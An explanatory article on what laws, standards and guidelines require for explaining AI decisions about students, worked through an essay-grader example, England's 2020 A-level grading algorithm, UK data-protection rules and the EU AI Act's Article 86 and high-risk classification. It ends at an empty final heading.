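# Explainability of AI in schools and universities: what laws, standards and guidelines require, and what they leave out

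## What it means to explain an AI decision about a student

Explainability is the degree to which someone can account for the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system in terms that a given person understands and can use. In education, the output is usually about a student, for example a proposed grade, a place in a ranking of applicants, or a warning that the student may drop out. Schools and universities act on these outputs, and students sometimes want to know the reason. Whether anyone must give them one depends on laws, technical standards, product standards and guidelines. Even when one of these texts requires a reason, it may not specify what the reason must contain.

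### The decisions, and who asks about them

Seven kinds of decision come up often. Admissions software scores or sorts applications. Automated graders propose marks for essays and exams, and placement tools assign pupils to courses or levels. Monitoring software flags behaviour that looks like cheating during remote exams. AI-text detectors estimate whether an AI model wrote a text, which can lead to a misconduct finding. Early-warning systems predict who will fail or drop out, and tutoring systems pick the next exercise. The research survey *Trustworthy Intelligent Education* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also lists adaptive tests, which choose each question based on the answers so far.

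Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, class learning platforms and automated feedback as low-stakes, and admission, early warning and the scoring of important tests as high-stakes. That seems right for any single output, but less so when outputs add up over time. One badly chosen exercise wastes ten minutes of a pupil's time, but a tutoring program that keeps her on easy material for a year may determine which course she can take next.

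The explanation people need depends on how they will use it. Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, drew on the literature on educational testing to identify what different people need from explanations of automated scores. For students, the purpose of the assessment matters most. Summative assessment counts towards a grade or qualification, so a student needs to see whether the score is fair and whether it contains an error she can contest. Formative assessment exists only to help her learn, so she needs to know how her work falls short and what to do about it.

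Parents want to follow their child's progress, according to *Explainable AI in education* (Bellas, Ooge and colleagues, 2025), a report for the European Digital Education Hub, an EU-funded online community of educators. If the child is young, the parent is also the person who will complain. Teachers have to decide whether to accept an output, and then answer for it to the student. A principal choosing a grading platform needs to know how it behaves across all essays, for instance whether it marks one group of students too low, and has little use for an explanation of a single grade. Regulators need documentation and logs detailed enough for an audit, which few parents would want to read.

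### One essay and its explanations

Take an AI grader that scores an essay from 0 to 10 on argument, on evidence and on language, and then computes:

mark = 30 + 3 × argument + 2 × evidence + 1 × language

The pass mark is 60. A student scores 5, 3 and 4, which gives 30 + 15 + 6 + 4 = 55, a fail. Her teacher confirms the mark.

Transparency means disclosing facts about a system, such as that a school uses an AI grader, who built it and what data it takes in. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) examines this kind of disclosure, in which students learn how accurate the graders had been in the past and how large the training dataset was. Such facts do not necessarily explain why a student received a particular mark. Kieser and colleagues make a related point with a hypothetical early-warning system that predicts 93 per cent of exam results correctly in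 a test on 1,000 students. It flags 80 students, of whom 30 fail, and misses another 20 who also fail. A teacher who receives a warning can work out that 37.5 per cent of flagged students fail, but she does not know how confident the system was about the student in front of her or what in his record triggered the warning.

The marking formula is a global explanation, an account of how a system behaves in general. It shows that argument counts three times as much as language. An individual explanation, which technical writers call a local explanation, accounts for the output that one person received. For an individual explanation of her mark, the student needs her three scores as well as the formula, and a school could easily publish the formula but withhold the scores.

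A model's interpretability is how easily a person can follow the way it turns inputs into outputs. The essay grader is readable by design. Technical specification TS 6254, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, calls this intrinsic interpretability (ISO/IEC, 2025). A March 2025 draft of the specification notes that access is not enough, because people usually cannot understand millions of parameters even if they can inspect every one (ISO/IEC, 2025). For models that large, engineers analyse the finished model to construct an explanation, usually called a post hoc explanation.

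Not everyone uses these words in the same way. NIST (2023), the US standards agency, links transparency to "what happened" in a system, explainability to "how" and interpretability to "why". A recital of the EU AI Act, which Bellas and colleagues quote, makes explainability a part of transparency. Kieser and colleagues corrected their chapter after publication because they had said that another researcher's scheme put explainability at the top, when he had put interpretability there. A rule that requires "transparency" might therefore oblige a school to give reasons for a mark, or only to mention that software was involved, depending on its detailed wording.

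**Feature attribution** gives each input a share of the difference between this output and a reference output. If the average student scores 6 on everything, the average mark is 66. Our student's mark differs from that by 11 marks, which are divided among the inputs as follows.

| Criterion | Weight | Her score | Average score | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | 3 | 5 | 6 | −3 |
| Evidence | 2 | 3 | 6 | −6 |
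| Language | 1 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Total | | | | −11 |

Shapley values, a method from game theory, are among the most popular ways to compute attributions, and SHAP is the best-known software for this. The method guarantees that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the expected output, and that an input with no effect on the output gets an attribution of zero. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the Shapley value of an input in a linear model as the input's weight times its distance from the average.

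This simplicity depends on the formula being a plain sum. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) points out that in a linear model, the attribution for one input doesn't depend on the value of another. If the grader gave credit for evidence only when the argument scored at least 5, that credit would depend on both criteria, and dividing it between them would require a further convention.

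Attributions also depend on the reference. If we compare the student with someone who scored 6, 4 and 4 and so passed with exactly 60, her attributions become −3, −2 and 0, which makes argument her main problem instead of evidence. Both sets of numbers are correct, but a student who receives one without its reference cannot tell what it means.

**A counterfactual explanation** shows how the student's inputs would have to change to produce the result she wants (Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues, 2025, *counterfactuals*). One of several counterfactuals here is an evidence score of 6, which would have given her 61 and a pass. An argument score of 7 would also have given her 61, and it requires a rise of only two points, compared with three for evidence. So the attribution against the average student points to evidence, but the smaller change that would earn a pass is in argument. Neither kind of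 explanation considers which improvement she would find easier to make.

**Faithfulness** is how accurately an explanation reflects what the system computed, not how convincing it sounds. Kim and colleagues put it first among their four principles for automated scoring, arguing that everything students, test developers and institutions want from an explanation depends on it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives a testable version, in which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the system will do with similar inputs. The formula passes this test because anyone who has it can predict the mark for any set of scores.

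The ISO/IEC draft defines a "rationale" for a decision as an account of causes that affected the system's decision process, and a "justification" as information sufficient to choose that decision, whatever the system relied on. Under the draft's definition, an explanation may express either. If the teacher, when she confirms the 55, writes that the essay cites a single source, her comment may justify a low mark and may be the reason she agreed, but it doesn't explain how the grader arrived at 55. The grader's decision and the teacher's are separate, and an explanation of one does not automatically cover the other.

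### When a language model does the marking

This explanation is tidy mostly because the system uses a formula. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can mark an essay directly from its text. The school supplies the essay and the criteria and gets back a mark with a paragraph of reasons. That paragraph may be fluent and specific, but it is also generated text, and nothing guarantees that it describes how the model reached the mark.

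Kim and colleagues use this kind of text as their example of an unfaithful explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that asking a model for an explanation can influence the decision being explained, and that existing tests of faithfulness may not suit explanations a model gives of itself. Attribution methods are hard to use instead because, as Kieser and colleagues point out, running the traditional ones on a model with billions of parameters takes enormous computing power.

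It is also unclear whether the model contains anything like a separate evidence score for the paragraph to report. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) examined 25 small LLMs as they scored answers from an English test for Taiwanese college students. The researchers had another model spoil good answers in a single respect, such as grammar, and compared the scoring models' internal activity on the good and spoiled versions. For the longer writing tasks, grammar, vocabulary and the other criteria appeared as partly distinct patterns. The researchers then pushed the internal activity along one pattern or another and measured the effect on the score. If the criteria worked like the weights in the formula, a push on grammar should restore the score of a grammar-damaged answer better than a push on vocabulary does. The advantage was about 2 per cent of the effect, and it was not detectable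 in any of the ten comparisons that they could properly test. This was true even for the seven models whose scores agreed best with human raters.

These were base models, not trained as graders or chat assistants, and the largest had about 10 billion parameters, so a commercial grader may well behave differently. Still, agreement with human markers is the usual evidence that a grader works, and these models showed it even though the criteria did not operate separately within them. A comment such as "you lost six marks for weak evidence" would therefore not have referred to anything definite.

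The comments can still be useful. Mayne and colleagues, whose study was not about education, found that explanations from 18 models helped observers predict the models' behaviour, although 5 to 15 per cent were highly misleading. *From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) scored teaching quality from classroom transcripts and found SHAP attributions more faithful than the evidence that LLMs selected. But a student with a failing mark cannot tell from the wording whether her comment is one of the misleading ones.

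Some test developers avoid the problem by limiting what the LLM does. According to Huang and colleagues, each feature score that an LLM produces for the Duolingo English Test covers only one component of writing, so the developer can measure how much each component adds to the total. Kim and colleagues built a similar system for scoring short answers. An LLM first lists at most 15 ideas found in students' responses, and a model then labels each new answer as containing each idea fully, partly or not at all. The score is a weighted sum of these labels, and a teacher who disagrees with a label can correct it and recompute the score. On ten test questions, the system's agreement with human scores was on average within 0.06 of that of the best system whose scoring people can't interpret, on a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

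That is a small loss, at least for answers of one to five sentences. Long essays would probably be harder to break into a checklist. The design also explains only part of the score, since a reader can inspect the sum but a model still chose the labels. Similarly, the formula in the essay grader above explains how 5, 3 and 4 become 55, but not why the evidence deserved a 3. A reader can at least check that 3 against the essay. Designs like these remain rare in practice. In a 2023 US National Center for Education Statistics competition to score mathematics answers, several entries came close to human accuracy, but Kim and colleagues report that none met the criteria for interpretability.

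### Four kinds of instrument, five questions

Developers can build graders that they can explain, though this involves trade-offs, or graders that only produce explanations. Laws, standards and guidelines could push developers, or the schools that buy from them, towards the first kind. These differ mainly in what happens to someone who ignores them.

*Binding law* includes statutes, regulations and the judgments that interpret them, and a court or public authority can enforce it. Bellas and colleagues explain that in the EU, both the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) apply when an AI system processes personal data. The AI Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used in education, and grants a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions.

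A *technical standard* is a specification that experts agree on within a standards body. TS 6254 is one example. ISO/IEC (2025) also publishes ISO/IEC 12792, a taxonomy of the information that makes an AI system transparent, and sells it for 181 Swiss francs. Following a standard is voluntary unless a contract or a law requires it. The EU also has harmonised standards, which are voluntary but have legal effect. Once the EU's Official Journal cites one, the law presumes that those who follow it comply with the legal requirements it covers.

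A *product standard* sets the conditions that an educational product must meet to earn a quality mark or a place on a purchaser's list. A company whose product falls short loses the mark, and perhaps the sale. *Guidelines* give advice on how to use AI, and *competency frameworks* give advice on what teachers or students should know about it. NIST calls its guidance on managing AI risks voluntary. Advice can still have effects, for instance when a school writes it into its rules, but a student usually cannot enforce a guideline in court.

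Five questions make such different texts comparable. The failed essay shows how much can turn on each.

1. **Which decisions does it cover?** Several data-protection rights apply only to a solely automated decision, one taken without meaningful human involvement. The teacher confirmed the 55. If she read the essay first, the student may fall outside those rights, and if she only clicked a button, she may not.
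2. **Who must explain?** EU law separates the provider, which develops an AI system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. The company that sells the grader knows the formula, while the school knows the student and holds her essay. A duty on one of them may be impossible to fulfil without the other.
3. **To whom?** Technical documentation that goes to a regulator, or instructions that go to the teacher, may never reach the student.
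4. **With what content?** A notice that the school used an AI grader, the formula, the attributions −3, −6 and −2, and the news that a 6 for evidence would have meant a pass are four different answers to "why did I fail?" A bare duty to "explain" does not choose between them, nor does it rule out a fluent paragraph from an LLM.
5. **Who checks?** An inspector can confirm that the student received an explanation without ever asking whether it was faithful. To test that, somebody needs access to the grader itself and the skill to examine it.

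## England's 2020 exam grades: a published algorithm without individual explanations

In March 2020 the UK government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of COVID-19. Ofqual, the qualifications regulator, needed another way to grade A levels, the exams that many pupils take at 18 to get into university. It asked schools to estimate the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved in each subject, and to rank their pupils within that subject. A statistical model then produced the final grades. Ofqual published the method in detail, so the case shows how much a global explanation helps an individual pupil.

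Ofqual's statisticians chose the model's formula and filled it in from tables of past results, so it was not machine learning. In a policy paper, Ofqual (2024) warns against confusing statistical modelling with AI, which it considers "adaptive" and "autonomous". The 2020 model was far simpler than a modern AI grader, but pupils still could not find out from the published method why they got their grades.

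### How the model produced a grade

The teachers' grades were too generous for Ofqual to accept unchanged. According to its technical report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, these grades would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Ofqual trusted the teachers' rankings of pupils more, because research suggests that teachers are better at comparing pupils than at predicting their grades.

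The exam boards ran the calculation separately for each subject in each school. It started from the grades that the school's pupils had achieved in that subject over the previous three years, and then adjusted for how strong this year's pupils were. To do this, the model divided pupils nationally into tenths by their average score at GCSE, the exams taken at 16, and counted the A-level grades that each tenth had gone on to get. In Ofqual's example, 78.6 per cent of the top tenth got an A or better, compared with 6.7 per cent of the fifth tenth. For each grade, the model then computed:

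P = c + r × (q − p)

Here c is the percentage of the school's past pupils who got that grade or better. The percentages predicted from national figures are p for those past pupils and q for this year's pupils. If this year's pupils have better GCSE results than the past pupils, q is larger than p and the school's prediction P rises. The factor r is the share of past or current pupils with usable GCSE records, whichever is lower, so the adjustment shrinks when records are missing.

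Ofqual's worked example is a school with 35 pupils in the subject. For a B or better, the calculation is:

P = 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5 per cent

Rounded to the nearest whole number, 17 pupils get a B or better. For a C or better, P is 79.1 per cent, or 28 pupils. Eight pupils get an A or A*, so those ranked 9th to 17th get a B, and those ranked 18th to 28th get a C.

Suppose a pupil's teachers predicted a B and ranked her 18th. The model gives her a provisional C. The formula does not use the predicted B, and it uses her GCSE results only as part of the group's profile.

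Her grade could still change at the last step. The model converted every pupil's rank into a mark on a scale with 100 marks to a grade. The exam boards then moved the grade boundaries to match the subject's national results to a national prediction. The provisional boundary for a B was 400, and the formula gives the pupil ranked 18th a mark of 392. If the exam boards lowered the boundary to 392, she would get her B after all, because of results predicted for pupils in other schools.

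Small groups were an exception, because a few past results are a poor basis for prediction. Ofqual measured a group's size by the harmonic mean of its 2020 entry and its total entry over the past years, an average that lies closer to the smaller number. Below 5, the teachers' grades stood, which was always the case for a class of two, whatever the school's record. Above 15, the model used only the statistical prediction, and in between it mixed the two. For example, a group with 6 pupils in 2020 and 12 in the past years had a size of 8, which put 70 per cent of the weight on the teachers' grades.

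### Lowered grades and the withdrawal

The model lowered 39.1 per cent of the 718,276 A-level grades that teachers had submitted, mostly by one grade. It raised 2.2 per cent and left the rest unchanged. Nationally, the share of grades at A or better still rose from 25.2 per cent in 2019 to 27.6 per cent.

Much of the improvement came in subjects with small classes. In Latin, 72.4 per cent of schools had groups small enough to keep their teachers' grades, and the share of pupils with an A or better came out 19.7 percentage points above the national prediction. In mathematics, 9.1 per cent of schools had such groups, and the difference was 0.4 points. Results also varied by type of school:

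| Type of school | A or better, 2019 (%) | A or better, 2020 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (fee-paying) | 43.9 | 48.6 | +4.7 |
| Secondary comprehensive | 19.8 | 21.8 | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6 | 25.3 | +1.7 |
| Secondary selective | 36.0 | 37.2 | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5 | 20.8 | +0.3 |

Small classes in independent schools probably explain part of their lead, although Ofqual's figures by school type do not isolate the effect of class size. Ofqual replied that such changes differ between school types every year, and that its tests found no evidence of bias in the process. In an annex, *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020), it added that the model had adjusted teachers' grades by similar amounts across social groups. At A and A*, the gap between teachers' grades and final grades was larger for better-off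 pupils. This is consistent with the table, which compares results with the previous year's, not with teachers' grades.

Pupils received their results on 13 August. Computer Weekly reported that the Equality and Human Rights Commission had intervened publicly and that calls for the education secretary to resign were growing. Within days the government abandoned the model. It acknowledged "significant inconsistencies" in the results, according to a later decision notice from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) confirms that each pupil's final grade became the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's.

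### Why the published method did not explain a grade

Ofqual considered how easily schools would understand each model before choosing this one, and it published a report of more than 300 pages. A pupil could read the whole report and still not know her rank, her school's values for c, p, q and r, or the final boundary for her grade. As with the essay grader, the formula was of little use to her without the inputs.

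With those numbers, the pupil ranked 18th could have had a complete and perfectly faithful individual explanation, which is that the model predicted 17 grades of B or better for her school and 17 pupils ranked above her. She could also have had a counterfactual explanation. If three more of the school's 89 past pupils had earned a B, the prediction would have risen to 50.9 per cent, enough for 18 pupils, and her provisional grade would have been a B.

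That explanation would be hard for a pupil to use, because it doesn't refer to any of her work and she cannot change the grades of pupils who left years ago. After an ordinary exam, a pupil who doubts her mark can argue that an answer in her script deserved more, but in 2020 there were no scripts. She could reasonably dispute her rank instead, or whether the school's past results were a fair guide to her year.

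The appeal rules did little to help with either. The guidance for pupils and parents, *Summer 2020 grades for GCSE, AS and A level* (2020), treated appeals against the teachers' grade or ranking separately from a school's appeal over how the model operated. A pupil could not appeal against her teachers' grade or her rank, which was the main judgement anyone had made about her personally. Her school could appeal for her, for instance if the exam board had used the wrong data.

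Publishing the algorithm still helped people who wanted to judge the system as a whole. Journalists and lawyers could find both the exception for small groups and the gains of independent schools in Ofqual's own report.

### Whether a computer alone had decided

Data-protection law offered another possible route. Article 22 of the GDPR, which applied in the UK at the time, restricted decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Potential data protection challenges to A level results*, noted that even where a law authorised such a decision, the person affected could ask for it to be reconsidered or for a new decision that was not solely automated. The firm wondered whether pupils could use this right against Ofqual directly.

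Ofqual answered that it used no automated decision-making when it applied the model, because teachers and exam board officers took part in deciding the grades. The ICO repeated this in a public statement without saying whether it agreed. Decision Marketing's *ICO whacked for 'pathetic' response to A-level outrage* quotes the ICO as adding that the law requires fair processing even when decisions are not automated. After the government dropped the model, the ICO told GRC World Forums that it was still monitoring the situation.

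Lawyers were sceptical of Ofqual's position. Information Rights and Wrongs' *A-levels and data protection* (2020) found it hard to reconcile with Ofqual's own privacy impact assessment, which acknowledged that parts of the process were automated. IAPP's *A forgotten right gets into action in UK A level controversy* argued that a computer algorithm had produced the grades and that they engaged Article 22. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons was more cautious and thought that whether Article 22 applied could depend on how much teachers and exam boards had intervened, both at the start and through appeals.

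The answer arguably differed between pupils. In a very small class, the teachers' grade became the final grade, so a person had decided it. In a large class, teachers ranked the pupils but did not control the grade each place received, and examiners had no work to review afterwards, so Ofqual's description seems much weaker for those pupils. A legal challenge backed by the campaign group Foxglove argued that the profiling broke data-protection law, according to ITPro's *UK gov's "unfair" A-Level algorithm faces several legal challenges*, but the government withdrew the model before any court settled the point.

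### The UK's data-protection rules since 2026

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in UK law on 5 February 2026, but the change does not apply to earlier decisions. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and as significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

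The four safeguards require the organisation responsible for the decision to give the person information about it and to let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act does not specify what the information must contain. The EU court's 2025 ruling on the content of an explanation does not bind UK courts, so they may decide this differently.

For a pupil in the same position today, the first question would still be whether teachers were meaningfully involved. If Ofqual could show that they were, none of the four safeguards would apply. Otherwise, she could demand that a person look at her grade, but she might still receive only a general description of the model and not her rank.

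The ICO enforces these rules, so its view of "meaningful" matters. The ICO (2026) consulted on draft guidance between March and May. The accompanying *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports that organisations apply "meaningful human involvement" inconsistently. Regulations also require the ICO to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026) expected later in the year.

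The most detailed UK advice on what explanations should contain is an older, voluntary guide, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute. It covers decisions that AI assists as well as those it makes, so it would still apply if a teacher approved the grade. It distinguishes between explaining how an organisation designed and ran a system and explaining a particular outcome. It also lists six types of explanation: the reasons for a decision, who is responsible, what data was used, fairness, safety and performance, and the likely impact. Its second part, *Explaining AI in practice*, covers how to choose among these types and deliver them to the person affected, and describes tools for explaining systems whose workings people cannot read directly.

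Had Ofqual followed this advice in 2020, a pupil could have expected to be told the reasons for her own grade as well as the method. She could not have insisted on those reasons, because *The basics of explaining AI*, the first part of the guidance, describes itself as good practice and not a statutory code. The ICO has had all of the guidance under review since the 2025 Act became law.

### Ofqual's rules on AI marking

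For regulated qualifications, Ofqual has so far relied on requiring a person to mark the work. In September 2023 it told exam boards and other awarding organisations that AI may not be the sole marker. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* explains that Ofqual's rules define an assessor as "a person". Ofqual also cited possible bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency in how AI awards marks. AI may still support or check human marking. Other rules, including England's product standards for school AI, cover schools' everyday use of AI outside these qualifications.

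The requirement for a human marker does not itself entitle a pupil to an explanation. It also would not clearly cover a repeat of the 2020 grading, because a fixed statistical formula falls outside Ofqual's description of AI.

*Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for Ofqual, compares four kinds of marking system and finds that experts can fully interpret only the oldest, which scores features that its designers chose. Large language models may give the same answer different marks on different occasions. Williamson warns that methods for explaining these models after the fact can mislead, and that agreement with human markers is not enough to show that marks are valid.

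Ofqual updated its AI policy in July 2026 to say more about how it will support innovation, but it said that its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to the notice reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. In a speech that summer, reported in *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026), Ofqual's head, Ian Bauckham, said that AI could make the exam system cheaper and more accurate, but that it makes mistakes and reflects biases when used for marking.

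How much a human marker must do is less clear. Williamson suggests that if AI became the primary marker, people might mark every answer a second time, mark only a sample, or just monitor the statistics. Marking everything again would cancel much of the saving, but under the other two arrangements many pupils would get a mark that no person had checked against their work. She leaves open how much human involvement accountability requires, as a question for the regulator.

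## The EU AI Act: which educational decisions carry a right to explanation

Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person can ask for an explanation of a decision that rested on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if a teacher or an admissions officer took the final decision. By contrast, an English pupil's rights under data-protection law in 2020 depended on whether a computer alone had decided her grade. It is harder to say which educational software counts as high-risk and when the Article 86 right begins.

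### The conditions in Article 86

The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk has the current text on its *Article 86* page. The right covers decisions by a deployer, so the student with the failed essay asks her school for an explanation, not the company that built the grader.

The right applies only if the school took the decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. Article 86 excludes only the critical infrastructure systems on that list, so all the listed educational uses qualify. The Act is less clear about how heavily the school must have relied on the output. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, refers to decisions based "mainly" on it. If a teacher only clicks a button to confirm the software's mark of 55, the decision surely meets that test. If she marks the essay herself, arrives at 57 and then moves to 55 after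 seeing the software's mark, the school could argue that it decided mainly on her judgement.

The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. A refused university place or a failed final exam should qualify. The grade on an essay worth 5 per cent of a course mark might not, even if the software that graded it is high-risk.

Finally, the person must consider that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the condition refers to her own view, she does not have to prove discrimination before asking for information that might reveal it. A student who fails can usually cite the right to education, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects.

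Two exceptions narrow the right. EU or national law can restrict it, and it applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), interprets the second exception to mean that Article 86 does not apply wherever the GDPR's right to an explanation does. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical impact for this reason. But the GDPR right is weakest where a person signs off the decision, as usually happens with grades and admissions. Article 86 could therefore matter more to students than to applicants for an online loan.

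### What the school owes, and what it needs from the provider

A student who meets the conditions can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

The grader's role is fairly easy to describe. The school could say that the grader proposed a mark of 55 from the text of the essay, that a teacher confirmed it, and whether the teacher had read the essay. This is more than the pupils of 2020 could demand, and it would help a student argue that nobody really looked at her work.

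The "main elements of the decision taken" are harder to interpret. The decision is the school's, so the school might answer with the teacher's comment about the single source, which justifies a low mark but does not explain the grader's output. On a stricter reading, if the teacher simply adopted the grader's mark, the grader's reasons are main elements too, and the student should at least receive her scores of 5, 3 and 4 and their weights. The stricter reading seems better where the teacher added nothing of her own, because otherwise the school could meet its duty with reasons that played no part in the result. But the article does not mention weights, attributions or counterfactuals, and a school could defend the looser reading.

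*Enlightenment 4.0*, a study for the Austrian social ministry (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), confirms that Article 86 does not specify what information the deployer must provide. The article also sets no deadline for an answer. When the study was written, there was no case law on Article 86, although in November 2024 the EU's Court of Justice had received a first request to interpret it, in a case involving the company Yettel Bulgaria.

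BEUC argues for a fuller standard, in which an explanation covers the system's purpose, the specific data it used, how it used them and how it reached the outcome. It reasons that the right is meant to let people challenge decisions, which they cannot do without knowing what might be wrong. The recital supports this argument by calling for explanations that give people a basis for exercising their rights. However, BEUC is campaigning for official guidelines on Article 86, which suggests that schools do not yet have this standard to follow.

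A school can only pass on what it knows, and much of that has to come from the provider. Three other articles govern how this information reaches the school.

| Article | Who must act | For whose benefit | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | School | A system whose output the school can interpret, with instructions for use |
| 14 | Provider, through the system's design | Staff who oversee the system | The means to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it |
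| 26 | School | Student, among others | Competent human oversight, logs, and notice that the school uses the system |
| 86 | School | Student who asks | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 13 comes closest to requiring that an AI grader be explainable. The instructions for use must describe the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". If a grader has no such ability, its provider may have nothing to describe. The provider must still make the system transparent enough for the school to interpret the output and use it appropriately. But a school could arguably interpret a score of 55 if it knew the scale, the pass mark and the typical error, without knowing why the essay received that score.

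Article 14 concerns the teacher who supervises the AI grader. She must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, and to disregard that output. She must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. These requirements should help her decide whether to accept the mark, but they don't oblige her to tell the student anything.

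Under Article 26, the school must inform students that they are subject to a high-risk system that makes or assists decisions about them. That is transparency in the narrow sense, but without it a student would hardly know that she could use Article 86. The school must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months. A student who asks about a mark a year later may find that the records have gone. (Article 4 adds a general duty to support staff's AI literacy.)

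None of these articles requires the provider to supply an explanation with each output. A school that marks with a large language model might forward the model's own paragraph of reasons to any student who asked. The Act does not mention faithfulness. A false account of a decision does not seem "meaningful", but the school would have no practical way to spot one.

The Act's provisions for enforcing this right are also weak. Anyone with grounds to think someone has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, according to *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe. These authorities normally police products, and the Act requires them to take complaints into account in that work but doesn't require them to rule on each student's case. The Act's list of breaches with maximum fines includes deployers' duties under Article 26 but not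 Article 86, so each member state decides how to penalise a refusal to explain a decision.

In some countries it is not yet clear who would receive the complaint. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that several governments still had not appointed the necessary authorities. If the same company developed both the grader and the general-purpose model it runs on, the Commission's AI Office is responsible instead of a national authority.

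### The Commission's draft on the four educational uses

Point 3 of Annex III covers four uses of AI in education: deciding on admission or assignment, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing the appropriate level of education, and monitoring behaviour during tests. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May, explain how the Commission would apply these categories.

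The Commission missed its original deadline of 2 February for the guidelines, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026). The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), published by a software company, reports that the Commission planned to adopt one by the end of the year. The final version will not be legally binding. The part on general principles, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

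The table shows how the draft sorts typical tools.

| Use | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Admission and assignment | Software that evaluates applications, assigns pupils to schools or determines scholarship eligibility | A chatbot about entry requirements; a tool that translates and indexes applications |
| Learning outcomes | Graders whose marks count towards a final grade | Tutoring and feedback; a calculator that averages existing marks |
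| Level of education | Tools that recommend a course level or a special-needs placement to the school | Course suggestions for a student's own use |
| Behaviour in tests | Monitoring of online or in-person exams | Plagiarism checks on homework and essays |

According to the European Commission, classification depends on the purpose for which the provider intends the system, so human involvement does not change it. A placement tool is high-risk even if teachers can override its recommendations, because it could still misclassify pupils and harm their chances. Ofqual's 2020 argument that people took part in deciding the grades would have made no difference to the classification.

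For learning outcomes, the draft distinguishes between summative and formative assessment. A grading system is high-risk if it determines a final grade or an intermediate grade that counts towards one. Adaptive learning systems, tutoring systems and learning analytics platforms are not high-risk, because they generally support learning without deciding anyone's educational path. The draft does not name early-warning systems, which Kieser and colleagues class as high-stakes, but those that track students' engagement and alert teachers look much like the analytics platforms it excludes.

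The Commission's draft reads Annex III more narrowly than its wording suggests. The Annex covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". An adaptive tutor does almost exactly this when it evaluates what a pupil has learned and uses the result to choose what comes next. The draft lists automatic steering towards remedial or advanced material among the uses of such an evaluation, but three paragraphs later it excludes systems that adjust difficulty to performance. The Commission's reason is that formative tools have less effect on a student's future. That is often true of one exercise, but not of a year spent on easy material. A court might well read the Annex more broadly than the Commission does.

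Article 6(3) exempts some systems even if they match one of the four uses. These are systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of a completed human activity, detect patterns in past decisions or prepare for an assessment. The grade calculator, for example, performs a procedural task. The draft also exempts a tool that sorts applications into undergraduate and graduate piles, but scoring or ranking them is more than a procedural task.

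In the essay example, the formula on its own resembles the exempt calculator. A company could not avoid the rules by selling the formula separately from the model that awards the 5, 3 and 4, because the draft treats several systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision.

A system that profiles people cannot be exempt. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance or behaviour. The European Commission applies this rule to software that assigns pupils to public schools using their home address, their siblings' schools and their parents' status. It adds that AI systems in education will often involve profiling, so exemptions should be rarer in practice than the list of examples suggests.

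Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, and must register exempt systems in an EU database. The original Act required them to include a short summary of their grounds. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted that requirement in July 2026. The entry will still name the exemption, but a student or journalist will not learn from it why the provider thought it applied.

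### Cases near the line

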